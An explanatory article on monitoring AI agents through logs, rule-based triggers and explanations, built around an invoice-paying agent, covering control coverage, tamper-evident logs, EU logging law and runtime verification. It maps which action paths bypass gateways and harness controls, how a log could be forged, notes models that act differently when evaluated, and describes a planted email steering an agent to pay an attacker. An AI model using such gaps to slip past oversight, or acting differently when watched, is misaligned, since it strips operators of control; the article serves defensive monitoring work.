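# Logs, rule-based triggers and explanations as tools for monitoring advanced AI systems

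## What monitoring an AI system involves

Monitoring an AI system means observing what it does so that people can notice errors, misuse and harm, and intervene where they still can. Software engineers and computer security officers monitored their machines long before modern AI, but the task has become more pressing since companies began letting AI models run programs, send messages and spend money. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "monitoring" for any measurement of a system in working use, and finds that the field has not yet settled its terms or methods.

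Developers and operators rely mainly on three tools to monitor an AI system. The first is behaviour tracking, the systematic recording of what the system does. The second is triggers, which they use to determine whether an action is allowed. Triggers are conditions fixed in advance that cause a set response, such as a flag, a block or a halt, when the system's behaviour meets them. The third is explanations, which are accounts of why the system produced an output, drawn from its inputs, its internal states or its own words.

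### Agents, harnesses and traces

The model at the centre of such a system is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats it as a learned function from a context to an output. To carry out an action such as paying a bill, the model needs a harness, the software that passes it inputs, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A tool is a program that the harness can run for the model, such as a shell (a command line), a browser or a payment service. In a tool call, the model's output names a tool and supplies the values to run it with. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools.

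*Harness Engineering* (2026) defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model, while *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single agreed definition. For monitoring, the exact definition matters less than the fact that the model requests an action and the harness executes it.

A company might give an agent access to its accounts inbox, purchase orders and a payment service, with instructions to find supplier invoices and pay them when they fall due. When a furniture supplier emails an invoice for $14,200, the harness passes the email to the model. The model outputs a request for the matching purchase order, and the harness fetches it and adds it to the model's next input. The model then calls the payment service with the supplier's account number and the amount. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this cycle as a loop of reasoning,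 acting and observing, which the harness keeps running without a person guiding each step.

A trace is the time-ordered record of one run. It contains the messages, the tool calls and their results, and sometimes the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes while working towards an answer. A reviewer who sees only the last message, such as a report that all invoices are paid, has little evidence for checking the agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors from its outputs alone.

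### One payment, step by step

The request to pay $14,200 starts as text, and no money moves until the harness runs the call. Before then, software can record, check and hold the request.

The harness first writes the request to a log, with the time and the values. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises organisations to set up such recording before they deploy an agent, since they cannot debug failures later without it. A reader can see from the log that the agent requested a payment of $14,200 to a specific account at 9:14, but not whether the company permits that payment.

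The company needs a monitor, which is any program or model that reads a trace and gives a verdict on it. The monitor might apply a rule that *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives as an example from finance: no transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation. The monitor compares the amount with the limit, searches the trace for an approval and finds none. The trigger fires, and the harness holds the payment and alerts the accounts manager. The rule checks only the amount and the approval, so a fraudulent invoice for $9,000 would satisfy it. To catch that invoice, the company could add an auditor model, a second AI model that reads the trace and judges whether the behaviour is harmful, though that judgement can also be wrong.

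The manager now wants to know why the agent requested the payment. She could ask the agent, read its written reasoning, or have an engineer examine which parts of the email influenced the output. Suppose the answer is that the invoice matches a purchase order and is due on Friday. That may be the actual cause. It is also possible that the words "urgent, pay today" in the email produced the request, and that the model would have made it with no purchase order on file. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what actually caused the output, rather than merely sounding right. The manager can check the log to see whether the agent fetched the purchase order before it requested the payment, but not whether the purchase order affected the request.

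She then approves or rejects the payment, the harness runs or drops the call, and her decision goes into the log as well. For a payment under the limit, a program decides alone. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes the automated part of this chain as a loop. The monitor observes an event, appends it to the trace and evaluates every safety property against the trace so far. If the agent has violated a property, the software pauses the agent, rolls the action back or escalates to a person. If the evidence is inconclusive, the software adds one to a counter for that property and continues.

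An oversight stack is a combination of logs, triggers, explanations and human review in which each uses the output of another. How much it can detect depends on its coverage, which is the share of a system's possible actions that pass through a monitored point. For example, if a company monitors only its payment service, the emails its AI agent sends to suppliers are not covered.

### Where the tools come from

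All three tools are older than language models. Computer centres kept audit trails largely for billing when James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) proposed using them for security. It suggested working out a normal range for each user's hours and volume of data, and reporting departures from it. It also suggested alerting the security officer immediately when failed logons from one port exceeded a threshold, which is a rule-based trigger. Audit trails, it noted, would be virtually the only way to detect actions that are authorised but excessive, which an AI agent with valid payment rights could easily take. NIST (1997) later said that such a record should be sufficient to establish which events occurred and who or what caused them. Rules that block actions descend from the reference monitor, which Anderson described for the US Air Force in *Computer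 Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). This mechanism checks every attempt by a program to reach other programs, data or devices against a list of permitted ones. Anderson required that it be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Explanation on request goes back to expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues revised from a 1977 paper, describes MYCIN, a medical program for identifying and treating infections. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply and the goal that rule served. Typing HOW brought up the grounds for an earlier conclusion. These answers came from the rules that drove the program and a record of the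 consultation. A language model has no such list of rules to display, so its explanations need separate evidence that they are faithful.

### Before, during and after the run

Testing before release, monitoring during a run and auditing afterwards can all apply the same rule to the same agent. They differ in what the people in charge know at the time and in what they can still change.

Alamdari and colleagues define the last two precisely. Write each step of a run as a pair *p* of an input and an output. A monitor computes a function *f* that maps the steps so far to a verdict, for instance "violated", "satisfied" or "not decided yet". A log auditor takes a finished record of *n* steps and returns the whole series of verdicts:

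*f*(*p*₁), *f*(*p*₁, *p*₂), …, *f*(*p*₁, …, *pₙ*)

A monitor can therefore also be used as an auditor, by running it on longer and longer beginnings of the log. Using an auditor as a monitor is harder in practice, because an audit may take days and may draw on facts that came in later, while a monitor that guards a payment has to decide from what is in the trace at 9:14. The monitor can stop the $14,200 from leaving. An auditor at the end of the month probably cannot get the money back, but by then can compare the log with the bank statement and see that no furniture ever arrived.

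Some rules also leave it unclear for a long time whether the agent has broken them. Another of their examples is that the agent must eventually pay every valid invoice. An agent that has not paid an invoice has not yet broken this rule, because it may still pay later. The company would have to add a deadline before a monitor could report a violation.

Official guidance separates the stages less strictly. Rao and colleagues count both live monitoring and later measurement as monitoring. In the Australian government's standard for its agencies, *Statement 37* calls on them to define thresholds, unusual behaviour and other triggers for each level of alert, and to name who receives each alert. *Statement 38* also requires periodic tests after deployment, and operators who understand when, why and how to intervene.

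### Why testing is not enough

Developers cannot find every fault in an agent before release, so they also need to monitor it afterwards. Agents are meant to work without step-by-step instructions, and nobody can list in advance all the sequences of actions open to them. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, testing behaviour over many steps also costs so much more than testing single answers that most companies deploying agents cannot afford reliable coverage.

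Developers run their tests in controlled settings, but real suppliers send scanned invoices, reminders, corrections and complaints in combinations that no tester thought of. Rao and colleagues note that a model can behave differently even when it receives the same input twice. They also cite findings that some models detect when they are being evaluated, so these models may act differently in tests than in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that unexpected behaviour can emerge from planning over many steps and from agents interacting with one another.

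Even a perfectly realistic test would miss rare faults. Suppose the agent pays the wrong supplier in one run out of 10,000, independently each time. A test of 1,000 runs will then miss the fault with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. At 500 runs a day, the company should expect its first wrong payment within about a month of release. Anderson made the underlying point about computer security in 1972, writing that if a team hired to break into a system fails, one can conclude only that the system's security is unknown.

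*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls monitoring during operation a necessary layer of validation, but no substitute for the evidence gathered before and after it. Testing is still needed because it can expose a fault that causes wrong payments without risking the company's money, while a monitor on the live system can detect the fault only once that money is at stake.

Unexpected behaviour is behaviour that the people who designed the system and its monitors did not foresee. A known failure that recurs is not unexpected, however rare or damaging it is, because someone has already described it and can write a check for it.

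Paying the same invoice twice after a supplier sends a reminder is a known failure that accounts departments have long dealt with. If the agent instead wrote to the supplier and agreed to a two-year contract in return for a discount, that would probably be unexpected, though it might save the company money. Calling behaviour "unexpected" means only that the designers did not have it in mind, whether or not it is harmful. Once someone has noticed and recorded the agent agreeing to such a contract, that too becomes a known failure.

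### Counting a monitor's errors

A monitor can miss a harmful run or flag a harmless one, and a separate rate describes each error. The detection rate is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Suppose the office agent completes 10,000 runs, of which 50 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
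| Harmless runs | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and the false alarm rate is 199 out of 9,950, or 2%. Each rate is calculated from one row of the table. The chance that a given flag is correct depends on both rows, and here it is 40 out of 239, or about one in six.

Researchers often publish a single score instead. Alamdari and colleagues grade their auditors by F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct. The F1 for the table above is 0.28. This score is convenient for ranking methods on the same set of runs, but an operator cannot tell from it how many harmful payments got through. The two rates are therefore more useful for deciding whether to rely on a monitor.

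Filling in the table also requires knowing which runs were harmful. Alamdari and colleagues knew this because their agents worked in simulated environments, such as a delivery problem with trucks and a text-based cooking game, where software can read the true state at every step. A company with a live agent can investigate its 239 flags, but it can't tell the 10 unflagged harmful runs from the 9,751 harmless ones without reviewing them. If its staff reviewed 200 unflagged runs at random, they would find none of the 10 about four times in five. To estimate a detection rate, the company has to review far more runs than that, or plant harmful runs and count how many the monitor catches. Planted runs measure performance only on the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant.

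## Behaviour tracking: what a log records and what it misses

Rules, auditor models and human reviewers all work from recorded behaviour, so none of them can catch an action that left no record. Operators can record an agent at four levels: the model's inputs and outputs, the tool calls in the harness, the network traffic, and the events in the operating system. The levels overlap, but each misses something that another records.

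### One payment at four levels

A log of the model's inputs and outputs contains the text the model received and produced, including any written reasoning. If a supplier's email contained the words "urgent, pay today", an investigator would find them in this log. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) advise developers to keep this record in full by default. It can reveal a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an outsider hides in text the agent will read, and whether the agent then switched to a different task. It cannot show that a payment took place, because the harness may have dropped the request or the payment service may have refused it.

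The harness can record each tool's name, the values in the call and the result. From this log, the accounts manager can see that the payment service accepted the request for $14,200. The log is much less informative when a tool sets off other actions. If the agent runs a script through a shell, the harness records the command and the text it returned, but not necessarily the files the script changed. The log can also miss facts from before the run. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose log consists of browser snapshots, which may not show that someone accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. They therefore recommend recording each tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after use.

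For network traffic, a company can place a gateway between the harness and its tools, which is a program that checks each request and passes it on or refuses it. Its log of these requests is nearly as detailed as the harness log and has the advantage of coming from a separate program. For other connections, a network log usually shows only the address, the time and the amount of data, because encryption hides the content. If the agent edits a list of supplier bank details on its own machine, there is no network traffic to record.

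The lowest level is the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs need the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, so a sensor there can record actions that the harness log omits. One entry might show that process 3127 opened the list of bank details at 9:13. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) points out that such an entry does not identify the tool call behind the event or contain the data that the process read or wrote. The sensor also records processes that have nothing to do with the agent. An investigator would have to match process 3127 to the invoice run using times, file names and the history of which process started which.

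### A sample entry and two formats

Here is an entry that the harness might write when the invoice agent requests the payment:

```
time        2026-10-05 09:14:07 UTC
entry id    7c1e-0b52
trace id    run-0412
span id     step-06
agent       invoice-agent, version 3.2
surface     operational
event       start
tool        create_payment
call id     call-0093
arguments   payee: Hollis Furniture; account: ending 8841;
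            amount: 14,200.00 USD
```

The trace identifier is the same for every entry in this run, and the span identifier marks one step within it. A reader can use them to connect the payment to the email and the purchase order that came before it. The arguments are the values in the tool call, and a rule such as the $10,000 limit needs them to work. The entry records only the start of the call, so a reader has to find the outcome in a later entry with the same call identifier.

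The layout of this entry follows *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026), which sorts events into three "surfaces". The operational surface covers the agent program's steps, with their timing and results. The cognitive surface covers exchanges with the model, including prompts, answers and written reasoning. The contextual surface covers the agent's interactions with outside systems such as databases, files and web services. For the furniture invoice, the operational entry might record the call to the payment tool, the cognitive entry might contain the sentence "the invoice matches the purchase order", and the contextual entry might record the web request that reached the bank.

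AgentTrace collects these entries by wrapping the agent's functions in recording code when the program starts, so developers do not have to rewrite the agent. Each wrapped function produces one entry when it starts and another when it finishes or fails. AgentTrace records written reasoning only if the model's answer contains a marked-off reasoning segment. It stores summaries of arguments and results, which could leave out details an investigator needs. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as low but publish no measurements of it. They designed the software so that a logging failure never stops the agent, which suits a developer looking for bugs, but a company that relies on the log to control payments would probably want to hold each payment until its entry is in the log.

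A more widely supported format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its own activity. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* set out common field names for tool calls, so that a company can read records from different products with the same software. The conventions recommend recording the tool's name and the call identifier, but they make arguments and results optional and warn that these may contain sensitive information. Software that follows the defaults would omit the last field of the sample entry. The log would show that the agent called the payment tool at 9:14 but not whom it paid or how much, so an auditor could not use it to check the $10,000 rule.

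The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add fields for the agent's name, version and conversation, but their status is "Development". Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved this work to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August.

### Measuring coverage with guardscope

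A detailed log can still have poor coverage. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope, a framework for measuring coverage by testing which of an agent's actions a control checks. A control here is software that evaluates actions while the agent runs, such as a gateway or a set of permissions in the harness.

They began by listing 15 action paths, which are the routes from a model's decision to an effect on a computer or network. They then described eight placements of a control, from none at all to one in the kernel, and worked out what should happen on each path under each placement. A control checks an action if the action passes the point where the control sits. A separate barrier, such as a network block, may prevent the action. If neither happens, the action bypasses the control. Some outcomes depend on how a company has connected its software. Counting the paths in each category gives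 the following table:

| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Depends on setup | Bypassed | Information available to the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | None |
| Gateway | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 | Content and headers of requests sent through it |
| Gateway with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | As above |
| The same, with local tools also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | As above |
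| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Tool name, arguments, session |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Harness and gateway information together |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Files, network addresses, process history |

A plain gateway is certain to check only one of the 15 paths. A control in the kernel could in principle check 13, but it would have no access to the tool name or session. For instance, it could detect that a process had connected to the bank's address, but it couldn't tell a $14,200 payment from a balance enquiry. A company that wants to enforce a payment limit therefore needs the detail available in the harness or gateway, even though controls there cover fewer paths.

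These figures count paths, and an agent does not use every path equally often. If the invoice agent sent 99% of its actions through the gateway, the gateway would check all of those actions while covering only one path in 15. That would be reassuring about routine work, but less so about unexpected behaviour, which may well take a path the agent rarely uses.

Five paths bypass every placement below the kernel, so a company could install a gateway, harness permissions and a policy engine together and still check none of them. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining these placements adds information but not coverage. The table supports this for harness permissions and a plain gateway, since adding the gateway leaves the count at five.

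However, the conclusion is strictly true only of the five paths. A gateway with a network block prevents one action that harness permissions miss, and it may catch others if the company has set it up to. The row for harness permissions with a gateway also seems to slightly understate their combined coverage. It lists two paths as bypassed, but a gateway alone would check them under some setups, and adding harness permissions should not change that.

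#### What the test runs found

The researchers tested these predictions on real software by running the same 15 actions under each placement. They replayed the actions through a real harness without a live model, so that every run was identical. Before each run, the framework tried one action that the control should refuse, and it continued only if the control refused the action and logged the refusal. Without this check, a control that was still starting up would have looked like one with poor coverage.

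During the run, a separate sensor recorded events in the kernel. The framework checked the control's own log against the sensor's record. For example, if the control reported that it had denied an action, the framework searched the kernel record for signs that the action had happened anyway.

The results matched the predictions for the types of action tested. With harness permissions and a gateway in place, the controls checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included writing files and starting programs, took effect unchecked. The gateway results were the same on two harnesses, Pi and OpenClaw, which suggests that placement mattered more than the harness.

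The kernel control, ActPlane, checked only seven of the 15 actions, a much worse result than the 13 paths in the table might suggest. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message. A kernel control checks only the kinds of event that its developers have attached it to, and ActPlane's attachments did not cover the tool calls. Its documentation already listed that kind of network message as a gap.

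ActPlane and the harness controls missed almost entirely different actions. Harness permissions and a gateway checked the seven tool calls, while ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions. Together, they would have checked 14 of the 15. Toyoda and colleagues did not report testing them together, but they recommend combining controls from different layers. Few products make this easy. Among the deployed systems they classified, gateways were the largest group, and only ActPlane enforced rules from the kernel.

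The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table rests on analysis of the designs. The list of paths is also a judgement, which the researchers reached by comparing proposals with two AI models, and it may be incomplete. Nor does a check guarantee the right decision. A badly written rule would let the $14,200 payment through a gateway with perfect coverage, and guardscope would still count the payment as checked.

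### Keeping the log trustworthy

Coverage is of little use if someone can change the log afterwards. A log meant as evidence has to be tamper-proof, like Anderson's reference monitor. The agent may have permission to edit files, and an outsider who gains control of the agent gains that permission too.

The usual precaution is append-only storage, where a program can add entries but cannot change or delete them. Its effectiveness depends on who enforces that restriction. AgentTrace writes to append-only files from inside the agent's own process, so the agent may have the same access to those files as the logging code. It would be safer to send each entry immediately to a separate service on another machine, which accepts only new entries. The agent should have no password or key that would let it administer that service.

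Hash chaining makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns an entry of any length into a number of fixed size, and a change to the entry should produce a different number. In a chain, the software calculates each hash *h* from the current entry *e* and the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

A toy hash chain can be checked by hand. Each entry's hash is the remainder when (31 × the previous hash + *x*) is divided by 997, where *x* is the number in the entry. The chain starts from a hash of 0.

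| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent fetches purchase order 4471 | 31 × 0 + 4,471 = 4,471 | 483 |
| 2. Agent requests a payment of $14,200 | 31 × 483 + 14,200 = 29,173 | 260 |
| 3. Manager, staff number 208, approves | 31 × 260 + 208 = 8,268 | 292 |

Suppose someone later changes the second entry to $9,200. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 31 × 483 + 9,200 = 24,173, which leaves a remainder of 245, but the recorded hash is 260. The forger could replace 260 with 245, but the third hash should then be 824, and the recorded one is 292. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every hash from the altered entry to the end of the log.

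Anyone with full control of the log can change an entry and recalculate the hashes that follow, since the calculation isn't secret. The company therefore needs to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere that neither the agent nor the log's administrator can alter. If an outside auditor holds the original final hash, 292, a rewritten chain ending in 824 will not match it. The copy protects only the entries that existed when the company made it. If the company sends a hash to the auditor once a day, a forger could still rewrite or delete up to a day's entries without detection.

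The toy function is too weak for real use, because a payment of $15,197 would also produce 260. Real systems use cryptographic functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has publicly shown two different inputs with the same hash.

Even a sound chain shows only that the entries have not changed since the software hashed them. If the harness recorded the wrong amount at 9:14, the chain would preserve the wrong amount. To detect that kind of error, the company needs a record from an independent source. Guardscope used the kernel as that source, and an accounts department can use its bank statement.

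### What complete logging costs

Storage grows faster than the number of steps might suggest. A harness typically sends the model the whole conversation so far at each step, so a log of complete inputs stores the early messages again and again. Suppose each of the invoice agent's steps adds 8,000 characters, or about 8 kilobytes, and a run takes 20 steps. The complete inputs then come to

8 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 8 × 210 = 1,680 kilobytes

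At 500 runs a day, the company would store about 840 megabytes daily. Storing only the new text at each step would take 80 megabytes, but an investigator would then have to reassemble what the model received, and could get it wrong if the harness had shortened or summarised older messages.

Privacy is often a bigger problem than storage. The invoice agent's log would contain bank details, the names of suppliers' staff and whatever else people put in their emails. A complete log can therefore attract thieves more than the systems it protects. OpenTelemetry leaves message content out by default because it can be sensitive and large. For live systems where either is a concern, it recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the log. A company can then give engineers access to timings and errors without letting them read the messages. Ezell and colleagues similarly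 suggest that incident reports include a redacted log and that investigators get more complete logs on request.

Both problems give companies a reason to delete logs early, which can destroy evidence before anyone knows they need it. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. If a quarterly audit uncovered the furniture company's fraudulent invoice, a log kept for only 30 days could already be gone. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the two developers stored no data by default. A full investigation may then be impossible unless the customer has kept its own log.

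As a compromise, they propose keeping complete logs for a set initial period and extending it when an incident needs further investigation. They would also keep logs for longer where an agent has access to purchasing accounts or helps with financial decisions. An agent that pays invoices would seem to qualify for this longer retention, even if it has never made a known mistake.

### The legal duty to log

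Article 12 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, or to monitoring by the provider after the system goes on the market and by the organisation that uses it. The article does not specify the exact fields for most systems, but for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the log must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

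Article 19 of the 2024 text requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use a high-risk system.

These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The delay covers most of the duties in Chapter III of the Act, which contains the logging articles.

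According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into products covered by EU safety legislation. An agent that only pays suppliers is probably outside these categories, so its owner could lawfully log much less under this Act. If the same company used an agent to screen job applicants, it would probably have to meet the logging requirements.

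The technical standards that would define an adequate log for companies are nearly final. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that it had reached the final-draft stage, and ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, listed it as "under publication" that month. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* still listed it as a final draft in September.

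European standards bodies are also preparing their own logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), and sent a draft to their national members for comment in May. Smith links both documents to Article 12. In January 2026, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* listed 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date of the European version of the international standard. If it is published then, companies will have less than six months to adapt their logs before the first high-risk duties begin.

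## Rule-based triggers: what a rule can decide

A log can record that the agent requested a payment of $14,200, but to stop the payment, the company needs a trigger. A trigger consists of an event, a condition and a response. The event determines when the monitor checks the condition, and the response is what the software does if the condition holds.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing such rules. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send $100 to Bob. The user means a son of that name, but the agent might find a colleague called Bob instead, so the rule makes the agent ask for confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member. In the same style, the invoice company could write its $10,000 limit as follows:

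```
rule @large_payment
trigger
    create_payment
check
    amount_above(10000)
    !has_approval
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The event here is a request to call the payment tool, and the monitor checks the rule before the harness runs the call. The response follows only if every line under "check" is true. The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule holds any payment above $10,000 that nobody has approved. Other AgentSpec rules start from a change in the agent's surroundings, such as a self-driving car detecting a pedestrian, or from the end of a task.

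Each condition names a small program that someone has to write. `amount_above` only has to read one number in the call, but `has_approval` has to search the trace, and its author must decide what to search for. If the manager writes "fine by me" in an email, that might count as approval, or it might refer to a different invoice. Two companies could use the same rule and stop different payments because their programs search for different things.

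Wang and colleagues tested their rules on code-writing agents, simulated household robots and self-driving software. The rules intercepted more than 90% of unsafe code executions and all the hazardous robot actions in ten categories, with delays of milliseconds. People had written these rules for known hazards. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the robot rules instead, about 96% of the actions its rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

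### From a record to a halt

The mildest response is only to record that the condition held. A flag also alerts a person, but the run continues, so the $14,200 may be gone before anyone reads the alert. A request for approval holds the call until someone decides. A block refuses the call but lets the agent continue its other work, while a halt ends the run.

AgentSpec offers versions of several of these responses. It can also run an action that the rule's author chose in advance, or have a language model re-examine the situation and choose the next step. The right response depends partly on whether anyone can undo the agent's action. A flag is probably enough for a badly worded internal note, which the agent's owner can correct later, but not for a bank transfer. The right response also depends on how often the rule fires by mistake, since each mistaken request for approval takes up a manager's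 time and each mistaken halt leaves work undone.

Halting an agent midway through a transaction can itself do harm. Suppose the agent pays an invoice with one call that sends the money and a second that marks the invoice as paid in the company's ledger. If a trigger halts the run between the two calls, the ledger still lists the invoice as unpaid, and the next day's run may pay it again. It would have been safer to check both calls before running either, or to let both finish before halting. Restoring an earlier copy of the agent's files would not help much, because the supplier would still have the money.

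### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

The ledger problem is one case of a general limit. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "nothing bad ever happens".

The proof starts from the information available to the monitor. It can inspect the steps so far, but not the steps to come, nor the steps the program would have taken in other circumstances. The policy must therefore give a verdict *P* on each run by itself. The run might also end at any moment. If a beginning *τ* is unacceptable as it stands, the monitor has to forbid it, whatever continuation *ρ* might have followed:

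¬*P*(*τ*) ⇒ ¬*P*(*τρ*)

Here ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". Finally, the monitor has to act after a finite number of steps. If a run *σ* breaks the policy, its first *i* steps must already break it, for some number *i*:

¬*P*(*σ*) ⇒ ¬*P*(*σ*[..*i*])

A policy that meets all these conditions is a safety property. Every run that violates it does so at a definite step, and nothing the program does afterwards can undo the violation.

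Schneider's example of an enforceable policy is that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows messages, and moves to "file read" as soon as the program reads a file. From then on, it terminates the program if the program tries to send a message. The invoice company could use the same design to stop its agent from emailing outsiders once the agent has opened the list of supplier bank details.

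A stop-only monitor cannot enforce the earlier rule that the agent must eventually pay every valid invoice, because no finite beginning of a run breaks it. Schneider makes the same point about the policy that nobody should wait forever for a shared resource, and notes that setting a maximum waiting time turns it into a safety property. With a 30-day deadline, the monitor could identify a breach on day 31. But halting the agent then would not pay the supplier, and the monitor cannot prevent the deadline from passing. As Schneider also acknowledges, this kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them.

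The ledger rule, which requires a ledger entry after every payment, fails for a different reason. A run that ended immediately after a payment would break the rule, so the monitor would have to forbid every payment.

A monitor that sees only one run also cannot exactly enforce rules about influence, because whether one value affects another depends on what would have happened if the first value had been different. For instance, to establish that the words "urgent, pay today" led to the payment request, the monitor would need other runs with those words removed.

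Schneider's result also implies that a company can write and test each rule separately, because several monitors of this kind running together enforce all their policies at once. A stricter rule also enforces any looser rule that it implies. In the extreme case, a rule that forbids every action enforces every safety property, because an agent that does nothing never does anything bad. A company therefore has to judge its rules by both how much harm they prevent and how much harmless work they stop.

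### What altering actions adds

A monitor can enforce more if it can suppress the agent's actions and insert its own. Computer scientists have proved that such monitors can enforce some properties that are not safety properties, such as the ledger rule. The monitor holds the payment request until the agent also requests the ledger entry, then releases both. If the run ends before the agent requests the entry, the payment is not made. This ensures that every payment has a ledger entry without forbidding payments.

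The method works only if the agent can continue without the real result of the payment. If the ledger entry needs a confirmation number from the bank, the agent cannot write the entry until the payment goes through, and the monitor cannot release the payment until the agent writes the entry.

A monitor that inserts actions creates new risks. It could enforce the 30-day deadline by paying any valid invoice that the agent had left until day 29. However, it would need access to the company's money, and a fault in the program that decides which invoices are valid could send that money to a fraudster. The company would therefore have to check the monitor as carefully as it checks the agent.

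### Four kinds of condition

The evidence a monitor needs depends on the kind of condition in the rule. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, distinguish four kinds, which would look like this for the invoice agent:

| What the condition concerns | Example | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The current action | No payment above $10,000 | The tool name and the values in the call |
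| Earlier data | No payment to an account that is missing from the company's own records | The results of earlier calls |
| Elapsed time | No payment more than 24 hours after its approval | Accurate timestamps |
| Meaning | No misleading emails to suppliers | A judgement about the text |

Rules that apply to a single call are the easiest to write and check, but many harmful actions look ordinary when each call is examined on its own. A transfer may be dangerous only because of where the account number came from, and a deletion only because nobody approved it. To detect either problem, the monitor has to keep some record of the run.

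A program cannot reliably apply rules about meaning. It can match words in an email, for example, but matching words is not a reliable way to tell whether the email would mislead a supplier. A company would normally need a person or an auditor model to judge that.

### The payee rule

Kekatos and colleagues wrote their rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Their rule about payees says that an agent may send money only to someone who has already appeared in the account data:

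□ ∀*p* ( transfer(*p*) → ♦ known_payee(*p*) )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | At every step of the run |
| ∀*p* | For every payee *p* |
| transfer(*p*) | The agent sends money to *p* at this step |
| → | Implies |
| ♦ | At this step or an earlier one |
| known_payee(*p*) | The account data lists *p* as the sender or recipient of a payment |

The monitor looks for a step where transfer(*p*) is true and ♦ known_payee(*p*) is false, which breaks the rule. The rule is a safety property because no later step can change whether the payee was known at the time of the transfer. Basin (2012) gives history-dependent access rules as an example of policies that a monitor can enforce.

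The researchers applied the rule to two recorded runs from a banking test. In both, the agent made the same three calls: it read the inbox, looked up past transactions and sent money. In the legitimate run, the inbox contained a supplier's invoice. The transaction history listed the supplier's account, so known_payee became true for that account at the second call. The agent then sent money to that account, and the rule allowed the transfer.

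In the other run, an attacker had planted an email telling the agent to "pay the March difference". The agent looked up the same history and then sent money to the attacker's account, which was not in that history and had appeared only in the email. No earlier step had made known_payee true for that account, so the monitor flagged the transfer.

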